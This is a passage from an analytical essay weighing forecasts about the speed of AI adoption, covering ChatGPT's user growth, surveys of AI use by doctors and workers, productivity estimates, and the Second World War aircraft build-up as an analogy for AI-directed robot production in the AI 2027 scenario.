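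The same arithmetic also supports the forecasters, because a larger fleet gathers evidence faster. After twenty years of development, self-driving cars could become common in less than another twenty. The limit hardly applies where software can check the results quickly and failures are harmless, as in much of programming.

### Alexander's reply about aggressive actors

Alexander's broader complaint is that the most aggressive actors will set the pace, and he bases it on a change in the technology. In the AI Futures Project's response, he writes that sepsis models and criminal risk scores dominated the debate in the 2010s because they were among the few places where that decade's AI seemed useful. To adopt a sepsis model, even the most aggressive hospital had to hold long meetings, pay millions of dollars, hire specialists to connect it to existing systems and send its doctors to training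 sessions. A doctor can consult a chatbot without any of this, and many people do so against their employer's policy.

Some companies are much less careful than hospitals. Shortly before Alexander wrote, an untested update led Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler" and post abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down, and afterwards people went back to asking it factual questions. Narayanan and Kapoor give the similar example of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in long conversations that its developers had apparently not expected. They add that, fortunately, such applications were not highly consequential. Alexander doubts that the stakes will stay low, citing press reports that the Trump administration might have used AI to set its 2025 tariffs, a claim the government denied.

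To support the argument, he reports that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in one year, and that 62% of programmers already used AI to help them code.

### What the surveys measured

The 76% figure for doctors is much weaker than it looks. It matches a 2024 poll by the trade publication Fierce Healthcare and Sermo, a social network for doctors. The poll had 107 respondents, according to epocrates' *The expanding role of AI chatbots in clinical decision-making* (2024). The American Hospital Association's *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024) reports that only doctors who already used general-purpose language models could take part. The 76% is therefore a share of chatbot users, not of all doctors. If a quarter of all doctors had used chatbots at the time, the same answers would imply that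 19% of all doctors used them for clinical decisions. Nearly all the respondents (97%) also said they checked the output in some way. Alexander, who is a doctor, says 76% feels right for the San Francisco Bay Area, but doctors there may well be unusually keen on new software.

For lawyers, Alexander gives the headline figure without the sample or the question. A count of everyone who uses AI at all does not distinguish a lawyer who tidies up an email from one who drafts a court filing. Some lawyers clearly do use it for filings, since they have had to admit citing cases that a chatbot invented, but those incidents are not a measure of how common the practice is. The programmers' figure comes from a survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and has the same limitation. Alexander's best evidence on programming is the Microsoft chief executive's statement that AI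 wrote 30% of the company's code. That figure at least measures the amount of work rather than the number of users, though Microsoft sells AI coding tools.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that most tasks are mundane, even in risky professions. Most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor thought this use was sensible, because even an unreliable AI can help catch errors, and they expected malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation to stop doctors from handing over their decisions to AI.

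Their figure comes from the American Medical Association's *Physician sentiments around the use of AI in health care* (2025), a survey that asked 1,183 doctors in November 2024 which of 15 uses of AI they currently incorporated into their practice. The relevant item was "assistive diagnosis". Its name does not mention chatbots or second opinions, so it might cover software that reads scans, and a doctor who asks a chatbot to look for problems in a treatment plan might not tick it. Narayanan and Kapoor also do not mention that the association described the overall drop in non-users as unusually fast for healthcare technology.

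The association repeated the survey in early 2026, asking 1,692 doctors nearly the same question. The table combines its earlier figures with the new ones, which its news editor Kevin O'Reilly reported in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (2026).

| Share of doctors using AI for | August 2023 | November 2024 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 6% | 13% | 39% |
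| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 14% | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 13% | 21% | 28% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 11% | 12% | 17% |
| At least one listed use | 38% | 66% | 81% |

The bottom row is the least certain. TechTarget gives 72% for 2026 and 48% for 2024, apparently from the same research, and *Physicians’ AI use doubles in 3 years*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, describes the 81% as "awareness or use". The rows for particular uses are also more informative.

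Doctors' use of AI for assistive diagnosis rose by one percentage point in the fifteen months to November 2024 and by five in the next fourteen, so the near-standstill Narayanan and Kapoor cited did not last. Its use for research summaries tripled over the second period. Such summaries can influence treatment, as when a doctor asks an AI for the current standard of care and follows the answer. The newer data favor Alexander on speed, even though his own figure was poor evidence. They do not show doctors letting AI decide, and Narayanan and Kapoor's account still holds on that point.

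### Who sets the pace

Whether aggressive or conservative actors matter more depends mainly on who has to agree. A doctor who checks a drug interaction with a chatbot needs nobody's permission, so the practice can start with enthusiasts and spread as fast as colleagues adopt it. One company that releases an untested chatbot can also cause harm however cautious its competitors are, so the most aggressive actors matter most for predicting when AI will first do serious harm.

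A company that wants a machine to act without a professional, whether by running cars without drivers or by replacing a doctor's judgement with a model's, usually needs the consent of regulators and insurers. Any one of them can hold it up, so the most reluctant sets the pace. *Lab vs. Life* anticipates a way around this, in which companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, out-compete those that follow them. That could work where customers are free to switch, but it is much less likely in criminal justice, because defendants cannot choose a court based on the software it uses.

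Economic gains depend more on what ordinary users do with the time they save than on either extreme. If AI lets every doctor in a hospital finish notes an hour earlier, the hospital will not treat more patients unless it also has the nurses, beds and appointments for them.

Alexander could accept most of this, because his scenario does not need hospitals or courts to adopt AI quickly. The adopters he considers most important are the AI companies themselves, politicians and their staff, and the military. Sepsis alerts and road tests are poor guides to how fast AI companies will use their own models for research. In government, the speed of adoption depends on the use. An official can ask a chatbot for a tariff formula in an afternoon, as Alexander suspects someone did, but an agency that wants a model to decide benefit claims has to answer to courts and legislators. Officials' use of chatbots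 could change policy long before agencies routinely use models to decide claims.

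## ChatGPT's user growth

Hospitals can delay the use of a sepsis model and regulators can delay robotaxis, but people can use a chatbot at home without anyone's permission. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released for free on 30 November 2022, is therefore a good test of how fast people adopt AI when there are few barriers. The best-known statistic about it is that it reached 100 million users in two months. Alexander writes that AI appears to be the fastest-spreading technology ever, while Narayanan and Kapoor think this statistic is irrelevant to the speed of diffusion. Four years of data now allow a better test than the first two months did.

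### Where the 100 million came from

Analysts at the investment bank UBS, not OpenAI, produced the figure, which they estimated from Similarweb's data on website traffic. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reports that an average of about 13 million people a day visited ChatGPT in January 2023, more than twice as many as in December. *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) gives the analysts' estimate for the whole month as 123 million unique visitors, 116% more than in December. This is consistent with the 57 million users that *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (ITIF, 2023) gives for December.

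So the January estimate was higher than the round figure of 100 million. Someone who opened the site on both a laptop and a phone may have counted as two visitors. But even if a fifth of the visitors were duplicates, about 98 million would remain, and the claim would still be roughly right.

The number became famous through a comparison with TikTok, which took nine months, and Instagram, which took two and a half years. That comparison used data from a different company, Sensor Tower. A widely shared chart later compared ChatGPT's two months with the early growth of Instagram, Facebook, Twitter, Spotify and Netflix.

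The series is hard to extend because OpenAI reports weekly users, the people who use ChatGPT at least once in a week. A monthly count also includes people who use it less often, so it is always at least as high. The table lists weekly and monthly figures separately.

| Date | Monthly users | Weekly users | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 57 million | | UBS |
| January 2023 | 100 to 123 million | | UBS |
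| November 2023 | | 100 million | OpenAI |
| August 2024 | | 200 million | OpenAI |
| September 2025 | | 700 million | OpenAI |
| Late 2025 | | 800 million | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | | 900 million | OpenAI |
| May 2026 | 1.1 billion | | Sensor Tower |
| August 2026 | | 1 billion | OpenAI |
| Late September 2026 | | 1.2 billion | OpenAI |
| Early December 2026 | | over 1.2 billion | OpenAI |

Interactive Brokers' *ChatGPT's One-Year Anniversary* (2023) gives the date of the first weekly figure, and Willison's *OpenAI says ChatGPT usage has doubled since last year* (2024) reports the second. OpenAI published the next three in *How people are using ChatGPT*, *1 million businesses putting AI to work* and *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). The figures for May to September 2026 come from The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. The December figure comes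 from DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays Bloomberg's account of an OpenAI press briefing.

The last big jump may partly reflect a change in what OpenAI counts. The company described the September figure as "our collective 1.2B weekly users", and AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports that the billion users announced in July covered all its products, including the programming tool Codex. But OpenAI's Adam Fry said that ChatGPT itself had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion users in two months, according to Schwartz (2026) in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*. OpenAI had aimed for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Hess (2026) in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, so it was about eight months late.

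### Did growth stall after the first rush?

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the chart captures only curious people who will try any app with enough buzz, and that the curve looks very different once those people run out. They cite ChatGPT's apparent growth from only 100 million to 200 million users "a year later" and conclude that the curve must have bent sharply.

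The remark seems to mix monthly and weekly user counts. ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, and OpenAI reported 200 million weekly users nineteen months later. The number of weekly users doubled from 100 million to 200 million in about nine months.

They were right, though, that growth slowed abruptly. With 13 million visitors a day, ChatGPT cannot have had more than 91 million weekly visitors in January 2023. The number was probably well below that, because many people must have visited on more than one day. ChatGPT's monthly audience had just doubled in a month, yet OpenAI did not report 100 million weekly users until November.

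But the slowdown did not last. ChatGPT added 100 million weekly users in the nine months to August 2024, and 500 million in the thirteen months after that. OpenAI published the figure of 700 million in September 2025, the month the guide appeared, so the remark was already out of date as a description of ChatGPT's growth. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly warn against forecasting the next three years from the first two months, but forecasting them from the lull that followed would also have been a mistake.

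### The apps in the chart

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the comparison itself. Instagram, Facebook and Twitter depend on network effects, so they become more useful to each person as more of their friends join. Their first users had almost nobody to follow, whereas ChatGPT's full product was available to its first user. Spotify was initially invitation-only, and Netflix launched with a limited catalogue and charged a subscription.

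These handicaps are all worst at the beginning, so the chart compares the products at the least fair moment. Network effects help later, because people find it hard to refuse an app that most of their friends use, so a later milestone should be fairer to the social networks and may even favour them. The News in Data counted the months from launch to a billion users and got 44 for ChatGPT, 49 for TikTok, 92 for Instagram and 103 for Facebook. (AFP gave Facebook only six years, but it launched at Harvard in February 2004 and took more than eight.) ChatGPT's count is also stricter, because the other companies reported monthly users.

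Much of the large gap between ChatGPT and Facebook is probably due to when they launched. Far fewer people were online in 2004, and hardly any had internet access on their phones. TikTok, whose international app dates from 2017, is a better comparison, although it gained users when it merged with Musical.ly, another app. For about two and a half years, TikTok was ahead of ChatGPT at the same age, and it took only five months longer than ChatGPT to reach a billion users. ChatGPT is one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history, but TikTok's growth was comparable.

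Narayanan and Kapoor add in a footnote that Pokémon Go and Threads initially grew at least as fast as ChatGPT. They call Threads, which could draw on Instagram's existing users, "something of a dud" despite its fast start. Although ChatGPT succeeded, its growth in the first two months could not have shown that it would.

The example of Threads is more useful now than when it was first given, because the biggest technology companies now also spread AI through products that people already have. According to company figures compiled by The News in Data, Meta's assistant took 20 months to reach a billion monthly users and Google's Gemini took about 41, both faster than ChatGPT. Google added its chatbot-like AI Mode to its search engine in 2026, and more than a billion people were using it within four months, according to *Google Has Lapped ChatGPT. Now What?* (Battelle, 2026). Google also says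 that its AI Overviews, the summaries it places in search results, passed 2.5 billion monthly users in June (*Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*, EconoTimes, 2026).

Someone who looks up a train time and sees an AI summary has not decided to adopt AI. Companies' own totals can also be much higher than outside estimates. Sensor Tower estimated that Gemini had 662 million monthly users in May 2026, when Google was announcing 900 million. The largest user counts are therefore the weakest evidence that people have chosen AI. ChatGPT's count is smaller but is better evidence, because most of its users had to seek it out.

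### Access and use

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is that "deployment is not diffusion", and it would apply even if the user count were exact. They write that what matters is how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. Two months is also too short for people to rearrange their work around a tool.

Their most striking evidence is that almost a year after "thinking" models came to ChatGPT, less than 1% of users used them on any given day. A daily figure understates how many people used these models. If each person who used them did so one day a week, up to 7% of users would have used them in a week. Even 7% would be low for the best models available.

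The example is weak evidence of slow habits, though. Use jumped after GPT-5 began choosing the model, which suggests that many people either did not know which one to pick or did not care. OpenAI could end that delay by redesigning a menu, but a redesign could not end a delay caused by hospital procedures or employment law.

The same gap has since opened for a newer capability. In late February 2026, ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users, while 1.6 million people a week used Codex, which writes and runs software for them, or fewer than one for every 500 ChatGPT users. Codex is mainly for people who want to build software, so it could never have appealed to everyone. Its weekly users had also more than tripled since the start of the year.

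People have also begun to use ordinary ChatGPT more. It handled about 1 billion prompts a day in late 2024 and more than 2.5 billion seven months later, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT now handles 2.5 billion prompts a day*. With 700 million weekly users, that is about 25 prompts per user per week. Prompts grew by roughly 14% a month over those seven months, while weekly users grew by about 10% a month over a longer period that includes them, so use per person was probably rising too.

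*The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) gives more direct evidence. People on individual ChatGPT plans sent about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month, and by then they had tried roughly twice as many kinds of task. Friar works for OpenAI, and the figures would overstate the increase if they covered only people who kept using ChatGPT. Still, the increase is the opposite of what one would expect if most users were trying a novelty and losing interest.

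Much of this activity is unrelated to work. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used software to classify a sample of conversations without people reading them. By July 2025, about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. Messages about work grew steadily, but other messages grew faster, and their share of the total rose from 53% to more than 70%.

ChatGPT's growth is good evidence that access to AI is no longer much of a barrier. A new capability can reach a billion people almost as soon as OpenAI releases it. This matters a great deal for misuse, because a person who wants to do harm does not have to wait for institutions to adapt. The growth is much weaker evidence of how quickly AI will change what a company produces, because a person can use ChatGPT every evening and still do their job the same way the next day.

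### The comparison with personal computers

Better evidence about work comes from a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss in their original essay. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans aged 18 to 64 in August 2024, less than two years after the first mass-market generative AI product, and found that about 40% used the technology. Personal computers had reached only 20% after three years. According to CFO Dive, 28% of employees used generative AI at work, and about one in nine used it there daily.

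The revised version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) finds that Americans took up generative AI faster overall than they did personal computers or the internet, but at work only about as fast as personal computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that the comparison ignores the high price of a computer and how many hours people spent using each technology. The price objection is strong for home use, where someone who already owned a phone could try ChatGPT for free. At work, the difference in price helps their argument more than they say. If a free website spread through workplaces no faster than an expensive machine had, price was probably not the main limit on adoption there.

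The economists have repeated the survey every quarter and publish the results through the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) and related series. Their current estimates for 2024 are somewhat higher than the ones they first published. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* adds figures on hours.

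| Among Americans aged 18 to 64 | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI at all | 44.6% | 61.8% |
| Workers who use it for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| Workers who used it for their job last week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of all work hours in which AI assists | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of all work hours that AI saves | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The share of adults who use generative AI rose by about two and a half percentage points a quarter, without accelerating or levelling off. PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* (2026) reports faster growth, with the share of adults who use a chatbot every week rising from 52% in February to 65% in May. This is hard to reconcile with Bick and colleagues' figures, in which fewer than 65% of people used generative AI at all, and the difference is a reason not to rely heavily on any single quarter.

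Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports the economists' more detailed results, from nearly 14,000 workers. The economists call adoption widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, and among laundry and dry-cleaning workers the share is 49%. But of the particular tasks examined, such as preparing a research report, fewer than 3% had a majority of workers using AI, and none had more than 70%.

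Some of the gaps between predicted and actual use are where Narayanan and Kapoor would expect them. A common forecasting method based on what AI can do predicted that 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use it, but only 16.8% did. The economists point to sensitive records as a reason. They also found that people who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks. Learning to use AI takes time, but the effect they describe is over months, and they expect use to deepen as more workers gain experience.

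### From hours to productivity

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about intensity relies on an early estimate from the same survey. AI assisted between 0.5% and 3.5% of American work hours in August 2024, which would raise labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. Each productivity figure is a quarter of the corresponding share of hours:

- 0.5% of hours × 0.25 = 0.125%
- 3.5% of hours × 0.25 = 0.875%

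The calculation assumes that AI saves people 15 minutes, or 25%, for every hour in which they use it. Any error in that figure changes the result by the same proportion.

The economists later asked workers how many extra hours they would have needed without AI. In November 2024, users reported saving 5.4% of their working time, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*. Across all workers, including non-users, the saving was 1.4%. The economists calculated that people were 33% more productive in each hour they used AI, as Bloomberg Law's *US Workers See AI-Induced Productivity Growth, Fed Survey Shows* (2025) reports. In mid-2026, workers used AI in 6.3% of hours and saved 2.2%, which implies a similar rate of about 35%. If workers judge these savings correctly, the earlier figure of 25% was too low.

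Workers may misjudge their time savings, since few people know how long a task would have taken without help. An employee who finishes an hour early may also spend that hour on something other than work. Bick and colleagues converted the 1.4% time saving into a productivity gain of 1.1%. At the same rate, the saving in mid-2026 would give a productivity gain of about 1.7%, roughly twice the top of the range Narayanan and Kapoor cited.

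That is a real change in less than two years, but it is small beside the effect of factory electrification, which they use to show what a general-purpose technology can eventually do. Spread over the three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch, 1.7% is about half a percentage point a year. Output per hour in American factories grew by an average of 5.6% a year in the 1920s, when electric motors had been on sale for decades and were only one of the causes of growth.

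### The forecasters' replies

Replying for the AI Futures Project, Alexander argues that hours are a poor measure of importance. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, he writes, and an official could have obtained a whole tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. He is right that hours are a poor measure of influence, since ten minutes of advice about a chest pain can matter more than a day of help with emails. A survey of time saved also misses cases where a chatbot improved a decision without speeding it up. Chatterji and colleagues think that support for decisions is an important part of ChatGPT's economic value.

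Hours of use are still informative about the narrower question of how much more people produce. If a few minutes of AI use a week were transforming ordinary jobs, workers should report saving far more time than they spend using AI. On average, they report saving about 21 minutes for each hour of use.

Alexander also expects the hours of use to rise quickly, even if only because AI is so cheap. As a forecast, this is a fair answer to the objection that personal computers cost more, because the forecast can be right whatever the reason for the growth. It is less helpful for showing that AI can overcome the other obstacles. For example, a low price gets an insurer's staff to try a chatbot, but the insurer still has to settle who is responsible when the chatbot misreads a claim.

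AI's share of work hours rose by about half in under two years, from 4.1% to 6.3%. Whether that is fast depends on whether the growth is linear or exponential. At the current rate, the share would reach half of all work hours around 2061 if growth is linear, or around 2035 if it is exponential. These two paths are roughly what the two camps expect, and seven quarters of survey data are too little to show which one AI use is following.

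His other measure is how much people are willing to pay, which he says is growing at a historically fast rate. The later figures support him. OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers in February 2026, and DoNews puts its paying users at over 100 million in December, though the second number may include business users, whom OpenAI had counted separately. People who pay every month presumably find the product useful, so these figures are stronger evidence than a count of visitors. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* also reports that the company's advertising business reached an annual rate of $1 billion less than 200 days after it began, but that revenue reflects the value of users' attention to advertisers rather than the value of AI to users.

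### Use at work and company profits

Other surveys of workers also show that AI use is widespread but shallow. In a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 American employees, half used AI at work, up from 21% in mid-2023, but only 13% used it daily, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* reports that the shares had risen to 53% and 16% by the third quarter. The 53% includes people who use AI at work only a few times a year.

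Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, found that about 18% of firms in the Census Bureau's survey had adopted AI by the end of 2025, when about 41% of workers were using it for their jobs. Part of the gap arises because the Census figure gives small firms the same weight as large ones. A gap would also be expected if many employees had started using chatbots without any decision by their employers. In December 2026, Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* put the Census figure at a quarter of all businesses and over 60% of those in computing and publishing.

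AI's effect on company profits has grown more slowly than its use. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit was flat at 37%. Tech Newsday also mentions a survey from the National Bureau of Economic Research in which more than 80% of companies using AI had yet to see productivity gains from lower costs or better use of staff.

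Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably count this in their favour, since they expect individuals to adopt AI well before organisations change enough to profit from it. However, profit is an awkward measure, because when every firm in an industry becomes more efficient, competition may force them all to cut prices, and customers will get most of the benefit. Flat profits could also mean that AI has little to offer many companies, however long they wait. The history of factory electrification does not help to distinguish between these explanations, because there too the national figures stayed weak until the large gains arrived.

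The surveys also provide little information about the adopters Alexander considers most important. Friar reports that in mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 working days of AI agents' effort for every day of human labour. The average American worker was using AI for about one hour in sixteen. Researchers at AI companies are such a small part of the workforce that their use could double again without noticeably changing the national average, so a slow rise in that average is weak evidence against the feedback loop in *AI 2027*.

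## Wartime industrial production

The surveys of ChatGPT users concern software, which a company can copy at almost no cost. *AI 2027* also predicts a huge increase in physical production, which would require building robots. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the project, bases his estimate of how fast this could happen on the Second World War, when American car companies switched to making weapons and the country's yearly output of military aircraft rose more than fortyfold in five years.

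### Kokotajlo's robot factories

Kokotajlo said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that he expects AI companies to automate their own research first, and so to reach superintelligence while most people still work much as they do today. To make more money or strengthen a country's defences, the AI would then need machines that can act in the physical world. Its owners would buy or partner with car factories and convert them to make robots, which probably need similar parts and materials to cars. Some robots would be humanoid, and others would drive, mine or build. At first people would do much of the manual work, including people who know nothing about construction, with the AI watching through their phones and telling them where each part goes.

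In the scenario *AI 2027*, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028 where AI plans production and their governments waive red tape. By the end of that year, the zones are making a million robots a month. An economy of such robots would double in about a year on its own, and faster if it could trade with the human economy, which takes about twenty years to double. A note to *AI 2027* says that factories are converted about five times faster than in the Second World War, and that the forecasters are very uncertain about this.

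Kokotajlo explained the factor of five to 80,000 Hours. He said the war shows what ordinary people can do with plenty of political will, and that the best industrialists are much better than the average factory manager. He thinks Elon Musk may be twice as fast as other leading industrialists, which suggests that nobody has reached a natural limit. A superintelligence should then be at least twice as fast as Musk, or four times as fast as the others, and he guessed "maybe" five. When his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked about lobbying, regulation and people's slowness to learn, he said he expects these to slow things down "enormously", which is why the process takes a whole year in the scenario. He also thinks the wartime record already includes such delays, because people had to overcome them then too.

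The multiplier is the weakest part of the argument. Differences between managers may show that better management speeds up production, but converting a factory also involves waiting for machine tools to arrive and test runs to finish. Nobody knows how much of the total time a perfect manager could save. The estimate also assumes that the government would again have emergency powers, since the wartime record only shows how the usual obstacles affected production under those powers.

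### The record, year by year

The Army Air Forces (1945) published the official count of aircraft in the *Aircraft and Equipment* section of their statistical digest. It covers the military airplanes that the government accepted from factories, including some it paid for in Canada. The count starts in 1940. For 1939, historians usually give a total of a little over 2,100, and the Aerospace Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1945* (1945) gives 143 for January of that year.

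| Year | Military aircraft | Growth on the year before | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | about 2,100 | | |
| 1940 | 6,028 | about 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 3.2-fold | 7 months |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 1.8-fold | 14 months |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 1.1-fold | over 6 years |

Over the whole period, aircraft output doubled about every 11 months. It grew fastest before the United States entered the war. Monthly deliveries rose almost tenfold in under two years, from 255 planes in January 1940 to 2,464 in December 1941, the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor. They then took 27 months to rise another 3.7-fold, to a peak of 9,086 in March 1944.

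Counting planes understates the later growth, because the planes got bigger. Almost half of those delivered in 1941 were trainers, compared with 8% in 1944. Over the same three years, yearly output of the two largest classes of bomber rose from 319 to 16,334, doubling about every six months. The services took 62% fewer trainers in 1944 than in 1943, so the flat total for 1944 does not mean that factories had reached a physical limit.

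### Willow Run and the converted car plants

The most famous wartime factory was Ford's plant at Willow Run, near Detroit, which made the four-engined B-24 bomber. It was a new building on farmland, not a converted car factory, and construction began in the spring of 1941. Ford delivered 24 bombers in 1942, 1,291 in 1943 and 3,991 in 1944. Consolidated, the aircraft company that designed the B-24, delivered 1,123 from its San Diego plant in 1942, and Ford did not overtake that plant until 1944.

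Ford started slowly partly because its methods depended on a fixed design, while the government kept changing the bomber. The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* explains that each change required slow, expensive alterations to the assembly line. Ford also needed more help from aircraft companies than it had expected. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, carmakers in general had trouble because they assumed that their assembly-line methods would carry over. Aircraft were more complex than cars, demanded far more precision and needed large open floors.

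General Motors is a better example of what Kokotajlo has in mind. Its Eastern Aircraft division took over car-industry plants that had lost their civilian work and built naval planes designed by Grumman. The division's plants at Linden and Trenton in New Jersey together delivered 26 planes in 1942, 2,546 in 1943 and 6,611 in 1944. So conversion did work, after about a year of almost no output.

Even so, the official list of plants shows that car companies assembled only about 11% of the military planes delivered in 1944. They also made many engines and parts, but aircraft companies assembled most of the planes, in plants they had enlarged or built. The increase in production therefore came less from converting factories than Kokotajlo's summary suggests, and more from an existing industry that expanded very quickly with government money.

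The best-known evidence that workers got faster with practice comes from the shipyards that built more than 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels with a single standard design. An early ship took over a million hours of labour, and within about two years the average had fallen to roughly half that. Economists long treated this as a textbook case of learning by doing, but Peter Thompson showed in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001) that much of the improvement came from extra equipment. Some also came from lower quality, and a number of the ships developed serious hull cracks.

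### What made the speed possible

The government was practically the only buyer of military aircraft. It stopped civilian car production in 1942, which freed the industry's capacity for war work, and later allotted steel, copper and aluminium among its contractors. Even so, planning was disorderly. *Production Planning and Organization*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, describes one programme replacing another before anyone could complete it. General Echols, who was in charge of buying the Army's aircraft, called this the "mass production of programs". William Knudsen, a car executive whom President Roosevelt had put in charge of production, kept asking the services how many pieces they wanted.

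Factories also had plenty of people to hire. In 1940 about one American worker in seven was unemployed, and many women who were not counted as unemployed later took factory jobs. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1944), plants that built airframes (aircraft without their engines) employed about 59,000 people in January 1940 and 936,000 in November 1943. Between those dates, monthly output rose 34-fold and the workforce grew 16-fold. Each worker was producing about twice as many planes, and heavier ones, but much of the increase in output came from hiring.

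Factories also had designs to work from. Every type of aircraft that the Army's air arm flew in the war was in production or under development before Pearl Harbor, according to *AAF Aircraft of World War II*, another chapter of the official history. Taking a plane from idea to combat rarely took less than three years and often took five or more. Intensive efforts did not shorten the process much, and jet engines had their main effect only after the war.

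The orders came early too. Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes in May 1940, nearly nineteen months before Pearl Harbor. That was about as many as the country had built since the Wright brothers' first flight. By July the British had 8,275 planes on order in American factories, and the two governments agreed Britain could order 6,118 more. By the end of October the Army had signed contracts for 18,641. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, part of the official history, credits the programme's success largely to this "bold prewar action" and the resulting factories.

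Early deliveries were nonetheless far behind schedule. Between July 1940 and March 1941, American factories produced 6,933 military aircraft against a target of 12,899. At the end of that period, the Army's main combat force had only 38 planes it considered first-line and fit for combat. Knudsen had warned that 50,000 planes would take two and a half years. Going by the monthly figures, factories passed that total in August 1942, about three months sooner than he predicted.

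Finally, the government tolerated waste that would ruin a private company. In 1940 General Arnold, the head of the Army's air arm, wanted to keep orders high even if the planes were not needed. He suggested selling the surplus to South American countries, giving it away or melting it down, "so long as industry is kept working at full speed without interruption". The Army decided to expand its forces instead. To save time, manufacturers often froze a design and finished planes with known flaws, which special centres had to fix before anyone could use the planes.

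### Field's critique

The economic historian Alexander Field disputes the common belief that the war made American industry more efficient. In *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022), he argues that total factor productivity in manufacturing, meaning output relative to the labour and capital used, fell between 1941 and 1945. It was still below its 1941 level in 1948. Companies had to switch from products they made well to products they had never made before. Shortages held up some plants while others hoarded materials. After the war, companies had to switch back, and much of what they had learned about making bombers was of little use for making cars. Field argues that the United States out-produced its enemies mainly because of capacity and skills it already had in 1941.

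Studies of individual plants seem to show the opposite. In *Learning by Necessity* (2024), Ethan Ilzetzki used wartime records of aircraft production and found that extra government orders raised productivity on the production line, mostly in plants that were already short of capacity. Managers improved their methods, sent work out to other firms and reduced absenteeism. But productivity can rise on every bomber line while the average for manufacturing falls, when workers move from products they know well to products they are still learning to make.

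Field's finding only slightly weakens the claim that factories could produce robots quickly, because inefficient factories can still produce a large number of them. It matters more for the claim that the robot economy would keep doubling. The United States multiplied its aircraft output partly by taking materials, factories and workers from civilian production, and a country can do that only once. Real GDP rose by roughly three-quarters between 1940 and 1944. At that rate the whole economy would have doubled in about five years, even with the previously unemployed back at work.

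Five times faster than that would be a doubling time of about one year, the figure in *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* does not derive the figure this way, and the match may be a coincidence. But if one accepts the factor of five, the figure is not wildly out of line with the wartime record.

### Which conditions AI could recreate

Training is the part of the wartime effort that AI could most plausibly recreate. Wartime factories trained newcomers as riveters in on-site classrooms, and an AI that watched each worker and corrected mistakes immediately might do this much faster. Finding workers may also be easier than it was in the 1940s. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that assembling 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the factories would take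 about 40,000 people, and running them would take between 40,000 and 120,000. American aircraft, engine and propeller plants employed about 1.3 million at their wartime peak. But the estimate leaves out the people who make the parts, and there may well be more of them.

In *AI 2027*, the workers in the special economic zones are people who have lost their jobs to AI and move there for very high pay. In the interview, however, Kokotajlo expects most people to still be in their usual jobs when superintelligence arrives. Either employers elsewhere adopt AI very quickly in the following months, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt, or the zones have to outbid those employers for workers, which they might be able to afford.

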